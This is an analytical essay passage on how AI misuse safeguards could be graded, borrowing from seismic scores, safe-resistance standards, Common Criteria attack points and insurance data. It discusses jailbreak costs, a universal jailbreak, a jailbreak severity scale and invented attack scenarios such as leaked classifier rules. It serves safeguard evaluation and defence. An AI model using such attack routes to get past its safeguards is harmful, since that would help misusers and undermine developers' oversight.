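The calculation for a whole market put three models' safeguards into one sum, which works only if a modifier of 0.05 means the same thing for each model. But testers describe safeguards in success rates, hours, dollars and arithmetic operations. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, developers have usually compared a model with its own predecessor, which shows progress but not how the model compares with its rivals. Building and safe inspectors faced the same problem long ago and settled on grades that insurers can use.

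### Scoring a building, and scoring its inspectors

FEMA's *Rapid Visual Screening of Buildings for Potential Seismic Hazards* describes a quick way to find the buildings that most need an engineer's attention. Trained staff score each building by its risk of collapse in a major earthquake. They identify the building type, look up its basic score, and add or subtract modifiers for features such as a weak ground floor or an irregular plan.

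The score is a logarithm. The early definition, in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *TI 809-51* (1999), is the negative logarithm of the probability that damage exceeds 60% of the building's replacement value. In base 10, a probability of 1% scores 2 and a probability of 10% scores 1. Adding a modifier to such a score multiplies the probability. For example, a hypothetical building with a basic score of 2.0 that loses 0.7 for a weak ground floor ends at 1.3, which raises the probability from 1% to 5%.

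A constant multiplier can be right for only one strength of shaking. The Pre-Code concrete frame was about 70 times as likely as the High-Code one to suffer extensive damage at 0.1 g, but only slightly more likely at 1.6 g. FEMA therefore fixes the hazard first, with separate forms for five levels of regional seismicity, from Low to Very High. The outcome must also stay fixed. The early score was for heavy damage and the current one is for collapse, so a score of 2 from an old survey may not match a 2 from a new one.

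A safeguard modifier m can be converted to the same kind of score by taking −log₁₀(m). The table shows these scores for the modifiers calculated earlier from FAR.AI's chemical-misuse costs and invented attacker budgets.

| Median attacker budget | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0.30 | 0.57 | at least 2.5 |
| $1,000 | 0.05 | 0.13 | at least 1.2 |
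| $10,000 | under 0.01 | 0.01 | at least 0.4 |

A safeguard score means very little without the attacker's budget, just as FEMA's scores depend on the region. Adding the scores of several layers can also overstate their combined strength. The two overlapping AI judges in Yang's test would score 0.98 each, which adds up to 1.96, but the pair scored 1.28.

The US insurance data company ISO (the Insurance Services Office, not the international standards body) grades how well communities enforce their building codes. For its *Building Code Effectiveness Grading Schedule (BCEGS)*, it collects 1,243 data points on how a community administers its code, reviews plans and inspects sites. It uses them to calculate two scores out of 100, one for houses and one for commercial buildings. ISO converts each score into a class, from class 1 for 93 or more points to class 10 for fewer than 10. Training, certification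 and experience are worth 33.5 of the 100 points, and a sample department earned 26.5 of those.

BCEGS classes are uneven, since class 9 spans 15 points and class 2 only 8, and the points measure staffing and inspections, not damage. Even so, Verisk (2017) added BCEGS scores to its US earthquake model to adjust the vulnerability of wood-frame houses for the quality of enforcement, but doesn't give the size of the adjustment. Insurers may also grant premium credits for buildings constructed under strictly enforced codes, according to *How Does the BCEGS Work?* by MTAS, an advisory service for Tennessee towns.

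One city's building-code grade worsened from class 2 in 2019 to class 4 by January 2025, mainly because of the age of its adopted codes, according to *Improving BCEGS Rating for Enhanced Safety and Economic Benefits* (2025), a memo to its council. A safeguard's grade should probably also worsen if the safeguard isn't updated, since a classifier that nobody retrains gets weaker against new attacks.

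An AI version of BCEGS would grade developers on how they pay outside testers, how quickly they fix jailbreaks, and how much of their models' use anyone can review. Attacking a finished model doesn't measure repair time, which can matter more than the strength of the intact safeguard. But a developer could earn a high grade for its effort and still have weak safeguards.

The existing grades closest to a common safeguard score are broad. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, cite the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index, in which a panel of outside experts graded AI companies. For risk assessment, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all received a C+, Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI a D−. That category covers how companies look for risks, so it doesn't distinguish how strong their safeguards are. FAR.AI put the cost of breaking the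 best OpenAI and Anthropic models for chemical misuse at more than 46 times the cost for Google's, although all three companies received the same grade.

### Minutes, tools and the cash in a safe

Testers of safes attack the product until they get in, much as paid experts attack a chatbot. The European standard EN 1143-1 scores a product's resistance by the tools used as well as the time taken. *Classification concepts in Burglary Standardization* (2020), from the European Security Systems Association, explains that each tool has a risk factor and a basic value, which reflects the effort of using the tool and carrying it to the site. Testers combine these two numbers with the attack time to get a total in resistance units. According to BSI, the British standards body, each grade requires a minimum total for complete access and, for safes and cash machines, another for partial access.

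In simplified form, the score is the minutes a tool takes multiplied by its risk factor, plus its basic value. Ten minutes with a quiet hand tool (factor 5, basic value 0) gives 50 units, and five minutes with a heavy cutting machine (factor 10, basic value 20) gives 70. The safe scores higher against the machine, even though the machine is faster, because fewer burglars would bring one.

ESSA's objections to grading safes by time alone largely apply to grading AI safeguards by expert hours. A test laboratory usually breaks into a safe several times faster than a burglar would, because its staff test regularly, study the drawings and have several tries. Products with equal resistance times can also differ in security. The two levels of the US cash-machine standard both require 15 minutes of resistance, but they use different lists of tools, and ESSA considers the higher level at least four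 times as secure.

ESSA also discusses machine tests, such as an automated drilling test for lock cylinders. Every laboratory gets the same result, but a machine can't react to the lock as it drills, the way a skilled burglar does. A fixed list of jailbreaks is also repeatable, but it can't adapt to the safeguard being tested.

The tool weights are the method's weak point. ESSA calls the allocation subjective and says that committees have to compromise on it. It recommends rechecking the weights every few years because the risks change, but that would be far too infrequent for AI attacks.

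Insurers limit the value at risk by attaching a cash amount to each resistance grade, according to the safe supplier Nauta. The manufacturer Wertheim puts the limit in private homes at about €40,000 for grade 0 and €65,000 for grade I. A hand-sized hole takes about as long to drill in either, but grade I protects much better against a complete break-in. This is rather like the difference between getting a single harmful answer from an AI model and finding a universal jailbreak. Wertheim notes that the same safe often qualifies for less cover in a business than in a home, and that a certified alarm can double the cover.

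A developer could likewise use a safeguard's grade to decide how dangerous a capability it may put behind that safeguard, rather than to estimate how much the safeguard lowers expected harm. Monitoring corresponds to the alarm, which the insurer credits separately from the steel.

### Scoring an invented safeguard with attack-potential points

Common Criteria, the international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, also rates the effort of an attack. Its evaluators add up points on five factors. The values below come from a guide by IPA, Japan's IT promotion agency, except the highest values for time, expertise and knowledge, which come from slides by GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips.

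| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | under a day 0; up to a week 1; up to two weeks 2; up to a month 4; over six months 19 |
| Expertise | layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Opportunity for access | unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
| Equipment | standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7 |

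Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022) sets the attack potential assumed at each of five levels of vulnerability testing: Basic for the lowest two, then Enhanced-Basic, Moderate and High. An attacker with Basic potential can carry out an attack that scores 0 to 9 points in total, while one that scores 10 to 13 requires Enhanced-Basic potential.

An invented chatbot runs on its developer's servers and has refusal training, classifiers and account bans. Bans interrupt the expert's long search, so his access counts as moderate. The other two attackers need only an account.

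| Way in | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Access | Equipment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An expert spends ten days finding a new universal jailbreak with specialised software | 2 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| A proficient user spends three days with leaked classifier rules | 1 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 12 |
| A layman copies a published jailbreak | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

IPA requires the evaluator to score every scenario, and the product has to resist all of them, so the lowest total determines the result. Before anyone publishes a jailbreak, the chatbot scores 12. It passes a test against Basic attackers but fails a test against Enhanced-Basic attackers. On the day of publication, its score drops to 1 and it fails every test. IPA's examples show a similar drop, from 12 for an expert who has to modify an attack tool to 3 for a proficient person who finds a working one online. IPA therefore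 tells evaluators to use up-to-date information and not to rely on past experience with similar products.

Unlike expert hours, the points score skill, inside knowledge and access separately from time. They also set an exchange rate between these factors, though nobody has checked that rate for jailbreaks. Going from one month to over six months adds 15 points, about 3 a month, so an expert's 6 points are worth roughly two months of extra work.

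The total also only ranks the attack. It doesn't measure how many people could mount it, so the modeller has to supply that estimate. A score of 12 would correspond to a modifier of about 0.1 if nine in ten would-be misusers had only Basic potential, but 0.5 if only half did.

Common Criteria itself uses more than one scoring table. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2025), a draft from the EU's cybersecurity agency, interprets the general method for one family of products. For smartcards, evaluators score identifying an attack separately from exploiting it. GlobalPlatform lists up to 6 points for the time needed to identify an attack and up to 10 for the time needed to exploit it. An AI version would need the same split between finding a jailbreak and reusing it. The smartcard tables shouldn't simply be copied, though. GlobalPlatform observes that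 developers regularly patch connected devices while many smartcards can't be updated, and a chatbot is much more like a connected device.

### FAR.AI's floor

FAR.AI has the most developed scale for AI safeguards. It ranks models by the dollar cost of breaking them and sets a pass mark, the Minimal Standard. Version 1.0 requires developers to deploy safeguards that prevent any known or readily discoverable jailbreak of the listed types from reliably getting practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Other developers already use a defence against each listed type in production. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed in July 2026, while the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, as did those on their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

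The dollar figures could be grouped into bands, for example one for each factor of ten. Grok 4.5 would then fall in the lowest band at $58, its average cost per jailbreak found, and in the second at $102 or $719, its costs in chemistry for attackers with and without a quick screen, respectively. Gemini 3.1 Pro would fall in the second band at $307 and in the third at $3,300. The bands would hide small differences, as intended, but the choice of attacker would still move both models by a whole band.

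At the weak end of the scale, there is good evidence that it measures something real. The *AI Security Leaderboard* reports a rank correlation of 0.93 between the success rates of random and expert-made attacks across the ten combinations of model and domain for Grok and Gemini, which means that both kinds of attack ranked the combinations in nearly the same order.

The scale can't rank models at the strong end, where Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both score ">$14.2k". By 3 August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave were already referring to a universal jailbreak that had obtained cyberattack help from GPT-5.6 Sol. This doesn't contradict FAR.AI's result, because its attacks didn't adapt to the model, but a buyer who had read the figure as the price of a jailbreak would have been wrong within weeks.

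Even the five domains may not be equally hard. Outside reviewers found the sampled requests in biology, cyber, and radiological and nuclear threats highly viable and clearly about misuse, or suggested specific fixes. They were more divided on chemistry and explosives, where they thought more of the requests could be innocent. A model that answers 75% of the chemistry set may therefore have given less help with misuse than one that answers 75% of the biology set.

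Developers can tune to this test. FAR.AI sent its unredacted report to the companies before publication, and it recommends that developers turn known jailbreaks into templates and test against combinations of them. It wants companies to fix these particular vulnerabilities, so each year a pass will be weaker evidence about unlisted ones. FAR.AI plans to revise the standard and says it deliberately held some attacks back. This is the right approach for a minimum standard, which is how FAR.AI suggests using it, for instance as a condition for selling to governments.

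### A scale that grades the breach

After Claude Fable 5 returned from its suspension in July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, developed with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale grades each discovered jailbreak on five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical).

An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds the scores:

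- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has
- breadth, or how many different offensive tasks it works on
- ease of weaponization, or how little effort and skill with AI models an attack takes once the attacker knows the technique
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker can obtain the technique

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero for breadth. The total sets a provisional level, which judgement can raise but never lower. Anthropic's reasons for raising it include a jailbreak that will take a long time to repair, or a single output that is very dangerous by itself.

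Capability gain depends on the date. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model finding Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found the flaw at that time, so the jailbreak would rate as severe. Today every scanner detects it, so the same model behaviour rates CJS-0. This is a sensible way to measure uplift, but risk modellers can't reuse an old grade in a new model without rechecking what other tools can do.

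Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. A modeller needs to know the multiplier, because a CJS-4 is 27 times as serious as a CJS-1 if "several" means three, and 1,000 times as serious if it means ten.

The discoverability axis gives companies an incentive to keep jailbreaks secret, because a jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero on it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that bug bounties for biological and similar misuse bind researchers to secrecy indefinitely, even after the developer has fixed the flaw. If a company applied the scale to such a bounty, its own secrecy agreement could lower the grade of its jailbreaks. Anthropic's cyber programme avoids this because anyone can report without such an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once the timing is settled.

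The rule that levels can only go up should help against understatement, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave see as the main danger when developers grade themselves. They write that a jailbreak one developer rates as most severe might barely interest another, and that companies like to boast of surviving outside attacks. But the rule can only help so much, because the developer also chooses the four underlying scores. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale and want other companies to adopt it for other catastrophic risks, with an independent clearing house doing the grading. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and says they dispute the severity of its findings. The Frontier Model Forum's rival draft is also limited to cyberattacks.

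Jailbreak severity grades can be turned into a score for a safeguard only if we also know how many jailbreaks occurred and how long each stayed open. Suppose, for illustration, that a safeguard has a modifier of 0.05 while intact, that a critical (CJS-4) jailbreak raises it to 1, and that a medium (CJS-2) jailbreak raises it to 0.15. In one year the safeguard suffers one critical and six medium jailbreaks, each open for 10 days and never at the same time. The average modifier over the year is (295 × 0.05 + 10 × 1 + 60 × 0.15) / 365, or about 0.09. Compared with an intact safeguard, the six medium jailbreaks together add 6 to the sum in brackets, and the critical one adds 9.5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask for published statistics on the number, severity and repair time of jailbreaks, which would let a modeller do this calculation with real data.

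### Grades for chat models, and certificates with insurance

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, has graded the safety of chat models since December 2024. Its AILuminate benchmark sends a model thousands of hazardous prompts and awards one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent. Most of the grades depend on how often the model answers unsafely compared with reference models, so the same behaviour can earn a different grade when the references change. MLCommons keeps the prompts behind the official grade private, which makes it harder to tune a model to the test.

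A draft jailbreak benchmark followed in October 2025. It measures how much a model's safety score drops under attack, but a smaller drop doesn't always mean a safer model. If one model's rate of unsafe answers rises from 2% to 12% and another's from 40% to 45%, the second has the smaller drop but still gives nearly four times as many unsafe answers under attack.

Insurers have started to link AI cover to audits. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that launched in 2025, certifies AI agents against its own standard, AIUC-1, and offers insurance alongside the certificate. This kind of cover is for businesses whose own agents might leak data or give a customer a wrong answer. A hospital attacked by someone using another company's chatbot is not a party to that contract. No insurer appears to have published terms under which a grade for misuse safeguards changes a premium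 or a limit, so AI has no equivalent yet of the €40,000 for a grade 0 safe.

The scales differ most in which conditions they hold still:

| Scale | Attacker | Harm domain | Access route | Date | Meaning of one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria points | A stated level, Basic to High | Security functions named beforehand | Counts towards the score | Re-scored as tools appear | A rank |
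| FAR.AI | Someone with its toolkit who doesn't adapt | Five, reported separately | The developer's API | Mid-July 2026, then each major release | Dollars, up to a ceiling |
| Cyber Jailbreak Severity | Left open | Cyber only | Whichever the jailbreak used | Day of assessment | "Several times" more serious |
| MLCommons safety grade | Sends hazardous prompts without a jailbreak | About a dozen, pooled in the overall grade | The system as submitted | Version of the benchmark | A multiple of the reference rate |

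None of these scoring methods provides everything a modeller needs. FAR.AI's comes closest for attackers with little skill, and the Common Criteria points are the only ones that describe several kinds of attacker at once.

### One score or a short profile

People who have to choose will want one number. A procurement officer can write "grade 3 or better" into a contract, and a company has a clear reason to improve if customers can see that a rival has a higher grade. Weaknesses also tend to occur together. FAR.AI's experienced tester found many more jailbreaks that worked in three or more domains than the random search did, and FAR.AI's ranking of the four models stayed the same under every change of assumption. In property, protection against one peril can also protect against another. Verisk reports that modern wood-frame houses on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts, built to resist hurricane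 winds, are also less vulnerable to earthquakes.

But Verisk handles that benefit with an extra coastal zone in its earthquake model, not by giving each house a general sturdiness score. A single score would be just as questionable for AI safeguards. In FAR.AI's tests of Grok 4.5, finding a universal jailbreak cost an average of $24 for cyber. The search found none for biology, which puts the cost there above $14,200. If $14,200 is used as the biology cost, the geometric mean of the two is about $580, which is some 24 times too high for cyber and at least 24 times too low for biology. Using the lowest cost would suit a buyer who wants a floor, but would mislead anyone modelling biological risk.

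Even "cyber" may be too broad a category for one comparable score. Anthropic divides cyber requests into four categories, and its classifiers aim to block ransomware and exploit development while allowing ordinary debugging and some searches for flaws that other models can already find. Another developer may block different requests. If a test counts every answered request as a failure, part of the score reflects the developer's policy rather than the strength of its safeguards.

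Established scales also usually give more than one number when conditions are taken into account. ISO scores houses and commercial buildings separately, and the insured value of a safe depends on its location and whether it has an alarm. An AI model's safeguards can likewise be described in a short profile with separate scores by domain and route. The rows below are invented examples.

| Domain and route | Share of the added risk without safeguards | Modifier |
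|---|---|---|
| Biology, public app | 40% | 0.06 |
| Biology, business accounts without stored records | 10% | 0.10 |
| Cyber, public app | 40% | 0.25 |
| Cyber, vetted specialists' accounts | 10% | 0.80 |

Weighting each modifier by its share gives an overall modifier of about 0.21. If criminals learned to steal specialists' accounts, the last row's share might rise to 30% and the public cyber app's fall to 20%. The overall modifier would then be 0.32, although every safeguard was as strong as before. Anyone publishing a single score would have to update it whenever criminals changed their methods, or it would go out of date without anyone noticing. The four modifiers would stay valid, and a modeller would only have to update the shares.

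Each row should list the assumed attacker, the date and version tested, whether the figure is a measurement or a bound, and the developer's usual repair time.

The practical objection to profiles is that testing is expensive. FAR.AI's random search cost roughly $3,700 to $5,000 for each of the two weaker models, and it covered five domains and only one route. Covering four routes would mean twenty rows for every release, and many would stay empty. Filling an empty row with a figure from a neighbouring row would repeat the mistake of applying Grok 4.5's biology result to chemistry. Entering a modifier of 1 until somebody tests the row is safer, and it gives the developer a reason to pay for the test.

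## What evidence could show that a safeguard modifier is right?

A profile with every row filled in would still contain only predictions. Nobody appears to have compared a figure such as its 0.06 for biology with actual harm. Many building modifiers also began as engineers' estimates, but people trusted them more after storms had hit many houses whose construction and insurance claims were both on record.

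### Florida before and after its building code

After Hurricane Andrew exposed decades of poor construction in Florida, the state adopted a strict building code that became law in 2001 and applies to all new homes. Simmons, Czajkowski and Done (2018), in *Economic Effectiveness of Implementing a Statewide Building Code*, used paid insurance losses to estimate its effect. The data cover policies, claims and losses across the state from 2001 to 2010, according to The Journalist's Resource. They found that the code cut windstorm losses by up to 72% and saved $6 in losses for every $1 it added to construction costs.

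As a modifier, a 72% reduction is 0.28. "Up to" makes that the most favourable figure, so a cautious modeller would use something higher.

Age is the main alternative explanation in such comparisons. A house built under the 2001 code was at most nine years old when the data ended, while older houses could have had decades of rot and loose shingles. If newness alone cut losses by 30%, the code's own modifier would be 0.28 / 0.70, or 0.40. Comparing houses built just before and just after the change is most informative, because they are almost the same age but fall under different rules.

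Selection is less of a problem in Florida because the code covered every new home, so owners couldn't opt in or out based on how careful they were. Location still matters, since new houses may stand in places with more or less wind than old ones. The researchers chose a state with plenty of wind. In a summary for Wharton (2019), the University of Pennsylvania's business school, they write that few states are more vulnerable to windstorms.

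The International Code Council's *The Florida Building Code Story* estimates that proper administration and enforcement of building codes reduce losses by an additional 15–25%. The council writes model building codes, so it has an interest in the result.

### FORTIFIED houses in Hurricane Sally

FORTIFIED is a voluntary construction standard from the Insurance Institute for Business and Home Safety. Its Roof level has requirements including stronger fasteners and a sealed roof deck. The Gold level adds protected windows and doors and a continuous chain of connections from roof to foundation. Hurricane Sally, which reached Alabama in September 2020 as a Category 2 storm, was the first hurricane to strike many of these houses at once.

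The Alabama Department of Insurance's *Performance of IBHS FORTIFIED Home Construction in Hurricane Sally* (2025) describes how FORTIFIED houses fared in the storm. The department ordered the insurers it licenses to hand over policy and claim records for houses south of Interstate 10, so they could not send only favorable records. Eighty-six companies responded. After removing mobile homes, policies without wind cover and some other cases, researchers at the University of Alabama compared 25,093 conventional houses with 1,705 FORTIFIED houses at the Roof level and 5,712 at the Gold level.

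The first comparison of FORTIFIED and conventional houses covered all claims. The second left out houses damaged by falling trees, which caused 46% of the claims and which the FORTIFIED standard isn't designed to resist. The third also left out those houses, and paired each FORTIFIED house with the nearest conventional house within a quarter of a mile, so that both faced nearly the same wind and rain.

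The department reports claim frequency and claim size separately. In the paired comparison, the 5,150 Gold houses had 290 paid claims and their neighbours had 1,228, a ratio of 0.24. The average claim was 5.5% of the home's value for Gold houses and 7.2% for their neighbours, a ratio of 0.76. Multiplying the two ratios gives a modifier of 0.18.

| Comparison | Roof level | Gold level |
|---|---|---|
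| All claims | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Without tree damage | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Without tree damage, paired with nearest neighbour | 0.23 | 0.18 |

Gold has the same modifier in the top and bottom rows largely because two errors roughly cancelled by chance. Gold houses tend to stand nearer the beach, where there are fewer trees, which made Gold look better than it was. Gusts are also stronger there (76 knots on average for Gold houses, against 71 for conventional ones), which made Gold look worse. An insurer paying for all damage would want the top row, while an engineer testing the standard would want the bottom one.

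Pairing neighbours controls for location but not for age. The first FORTIFIED houses were about a decade old when Sally hit, and the department deferred roof age to later reports. Part of the 0.23 for Roof may therefore come from having a recent roof.

Another group of houses helps show how much of the benefit comes from newness. From 2012, local governments in the area adopted codes that closely matched the FORTIFIED requirements, and many owners built or re-roofed under those codes without seeking a designation. Their houses or roofs were also fairly new. When paired with neighbours in the same way, houses under a Roof-level code had a modifier of 0.79, compared with 0.23 for designated Roof houses. If newness explained most of the benefit, the two figures should have been much closer.

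The department suggests that independent inspection explains the difference, since a FORTIFIED evaluator inspects designated houses and only a local code official inspects the others. That is plausible, but owners who seek a designation may also hire better roofers. Houses under a Gold-level code did about as well as designated Gold houses, with a modifier of 0.19, although this is based on only 27 claims.

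Before Hurricane Sally, laboratory tests and catastrophe models had put the reduction in wind losses at 20–50%, equivalent to modifiers between 0.5 and 0.8. The reductions measured in Sally were much larger, but the models could still be right because they average over every storm a house might face, including some strong enough to wreck any house. The strongest gust in the Sally sample was 109 knots. The department expects a clearer gap between Roof and Gold above 104 knots.

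There is little data from the areas with the strongest wind. *Resilience in Alabama* (Powell 2025), slides by the economist who led the analysis, counts 69 Roof houses that faced gusts of 95 knots or more, compared with 1,500 conventional ones. At the overall claim rate for Roof houses, 69 houses would produce about eight claims. Even at those wind speeds, average damage was no more than about 4% of insured value, so the Sally data cover only the low end of the vulnerability curve.

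The department promotes FORTIFIED and pays for retrofits, and the institute that owns the standard gave technical support. Two outside academics reviewed drafts. A study by people with no stake in the programme would be stronger evidence, but the size of the effect and the compulsory data make this one hard to dismiss.

### Cyber insurance, where the hazard chooses

Cyber insurance claims are a closer precedent for AI safeguards than storm damage claims, because cyber insurers price protection against people who look for weaknesses. The evidence below comes from the industry, mainly from Marsh McLennan, which brokers cyber insurance and sells advice on cyber risk.

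Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023) matched cyber claims with questionnaires in which organisations described their own security. The strongest result was for automated hardening, meaning software that applies secure settings to servers and operating systems. Marsh McLennan reported that organisations with it were nearly six times less likely to suffer a cyber incident than those without. That corresponds to a modifier of about 0.17.

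Later studies found much smaller effects. Organisations that regularly rehearse their response to a breach are 13% less likely to have a material cyber event, according to Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025). Phishing-resistant login lowers the likelihood of a breach by 9% compared with ordinary multi-factor login, according to TechIntelPro's report on the same research. These would be modifiers of 0.87 and 0.91. All of these figures cover only how often incidents happen, whereas the Alabama study also measured how much they cost.

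Confounding could account for much of the sixfold gap in incident rates between hardened firms and others in Marsh McLennan's data. Suppose well-run firms have a 2% yearly chance of an incident, badly run firms have a 10% chance, and hardening does nothing. If 90% of hardened firms are well run but only 20% of the others are, the incident rate is 2.8% for hardened firms and 8.4% for the rest. Hardening would appear to cut incidents by two-thirds despite having no effect. If it actually halved each firm's chance of an incident, the gap would be sixfold, and the true modifier would be 0.5 instead of the 0.17 that the gap suggests.

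Self-reporting adds to the problem, because a firm that wants insurance has a reason to overstate its security. Marsh McLennan also notes that insurers commonly require the controls it studied. Insured firms that lack a given control may therefore be few and unusual.

Marsh McLennan's *Make better cybersecurity decisions with trusted data analytics* uses ratings from Bitsight, a company that assesses security largely from outside the organisation, instead of a questionnaire. The analysts compared thousands of organisations that had suffered incidents with others that hadn't, and found a statistically significant correlation between incidents and Bitsight's measures. However, a good rating may be more a sign that a firm is well run than a cause of its safety.

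Unlike storms, criminals can skip hardened firms and attack softer ones. If they do, each hardened firm's claim rate really is lower, but some of the harm has only moved to other firms. The modifier would then be right for the insurer of one firm but would overstate the benefit if every firm hardened its systems. A safeguard modifier fitted to one AI developer's records would have the same problem if the records left out misusers who went to a rival.

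### What the experts' forecasts measure

AI safeguards have no equivalent of the Alabama claims. The closest substitute is the survey of 46 experts in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The experts' median estimates were 0.3% at baseline, 1.25% with more capable AI, and 0.4% with more capable AI and mitigations, which gave the modifier of 0.11 calculated earlier.

This measures a belief about a package of policies in an imagined 2028. The package included closed weights for leading models, jailbreak protection and DNA-order screening. The question did not specify how strong the jailbreak protection was, so the 0.11 would apply equally to the safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5.

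It may not even be the typical expert's belief, because a ratio of medians can differ greatly from the median of individual ratios. Here are three invented experts:

| Expert | Baseline | With AI | With AI and mitigations | Own modifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.80 |
| B | 0.3% | 1.25% | 0.35% | 0.05 |
| C | 1% | 5% | 4% | 0.75 |
| Median of column | 0.3% | 1.25% | 0.4% | 0.75 |

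In this example, the three median forecasts match those in the real survey and give a modifier of 0.11, but two of the three experts think at least three-quarters of the added risk would remain. Real forecasters disagree this widely about the baseline. In a later survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the middle half of the baseline forecasts for a similar event ran from 0.005% to 1%. The institute could show whether 0.11 represents the experts' individual views by calculating each expert's own modifier and publishing the distribution.

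Forecasters have also made large errors about AI and biology, in both directions. Most of the 46 experts thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

Forecasters in the later survey made the opposite error and overestimated how well novices would do with AI help. Active Site, a nonprofit, ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. The median forecast among 77 forecasters was that 27% of the novices with AI help would complete all three core tasks, compared with 12% of those with only the internet. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The virologists were furthest off, with median forecasts of 40% and 30%.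 When 65 of the forecasters learned the results, their median estimate of outbreak risk fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Some of these errors cancel out in the modifier. If experts overestimate AI's contribution fivefold, both with and without safeguards, the numerator and denominator are both five times too large and m stays at 0.11. An error about how well safeguards hold doesn't cancel, and neither the virology test nor the laboratory trial tested how accurately forecasters predict that.

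Righetti's model gives a similar rise in risk from AI, but this is only partly independent support for the survey's first two numbers. He co-wrote *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, and his model draws partly on a forecasting survey. His estimates also leave out mitigations, so they can't be used to check the 0.4%.

Testing a safeguard modifier by waiting for epidemics would take far too long. Rejecting an estimated risk of 1.25% a year with 95% confidence would require about 240 years without an epidemic. Any useful test has to measure misuse that happens more often.

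### What deployment records could add

Developers already hold records of more common kinds of misuse, including blocked requests, closed accounts, repair times and outside reports. Each could supply a different input to the risk model.

Blocked requests show that people are trying to misuse the model, but one persistent user can produce hundreds of them, and the count rises whenever the developer makes its classifier stricter. The number of banned accounts is closer to the number of people trying. The measured time from a jailbreak's disclosure to its repair would replace the invented 10 days in the earlier calculation of average protection, but it would miss any time the jailbreak may have circulated before disclosure.

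All of these counts miss misuse that nobody detects. Suppose a developer finds 100 successful misusers in the month before a safeguard change and 40 in the month after. The apparent modifier for the change is 0.4. But if the old monitoring caught half of successful misusers and the remaining ones are stealthier, so that it now catches a quarter, the true numbers are 200 and 160, and the modifier is 0.8. In general:

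observed ratio = true ratio × (detection rate after / detection rate before)

A safeguard tends to stop clumsy misusers first, and they are probably the easiest to detect. Detected misuse will therefore often fall by a larger proportion than total misuse, which makes the safeguard look more effective than it is. The opposite can happen if the developer improves its monitoring at the same time and finds misuse that it used to miss.

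Reports from victims, police and other companies can help estimate the detection rate, because they don't depend on the developer's monitoring. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate fish populations. Suppose monitoring identifies 200 misusing accounts in a year, outside reports identify 50, and 10 accounts appear on both lists. Monitoring caught 10 of the 50 accounts that outsiders found, so its estimated detection rate is 20%, and the estimated total is 200 / 0.20, or 1,000 misusing accounts.

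That estimate assumes that being on one list makes an account no more likely to be on the other. Blatant misuse probably gets onto both, which would make the overlap too large and put the true number of misusers above 1,000. The estimate is better treated as a rough lower bound, which is still much more useful than a bare count of bans.

### A test that needs no catastrophe

A developer could test a modifier on misuse that is common and does limited damage, such as help with phishing messages. Suppose it has built a stronger classifier for phishing. Before launch, paid testers attack the old and new versions, and the developer uses the results to predict how much phishing help will still get through, say 25% of the current amount. It files this prediction with an outside body so that nobody can change it afterwards.

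It then gives the new classifier to a randomly chosen half of its accounts for two months, while the other half keep the old one. Accounts that share a payment card or device go into the same half, because a blocked user may switch to another account. Both halves keep every other safeguard.

The experiment should count the accounts that obtain a complete, usable phishing campaign, not the blocked requests, because the new classifier changes how many requests are blocked. A separate detection model, which stays the same throughout and plays no part in blocking, searches the stored conversations. Reviewers who don't know which half of the experiment an account is in check the conversations it flags and a random sample of those it doesn't. The random sample is needed to estimate the detection rate in each half, which biases ordinary records.

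Here is a possible result, after correcting for detection:

| Accounts | Successful misusers in the two months before | In the two months after |
|---|---|---|
| Old classifier throughout | 80 | 120 |
| New classifier after the change | 80 | 36 |

The better estimate of the share of misuse that remained is 36 / 120, or 0.30, because phishing was growing and the half with the new classifier would probably have reached about 120 without it, as the other half did. Using only the second row gives 45%, which doesn't account for that growth. If chance variation in the two counts is the only source of error, the 95% range is about 0.21 to 0.44. This is consistent with the prediction of 0.25 and would have ruled out a prediction of 0.05 or 0.7.

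The 0.30 is the ratio of the new safeguard's modifier to the old one's. Finding m itself would require a group of users with no safeguards, and no responsible developer would offer the public a model without them. Checking the ratio is still useful for a risk model because it tests the inference from laboratory attacks to real users.

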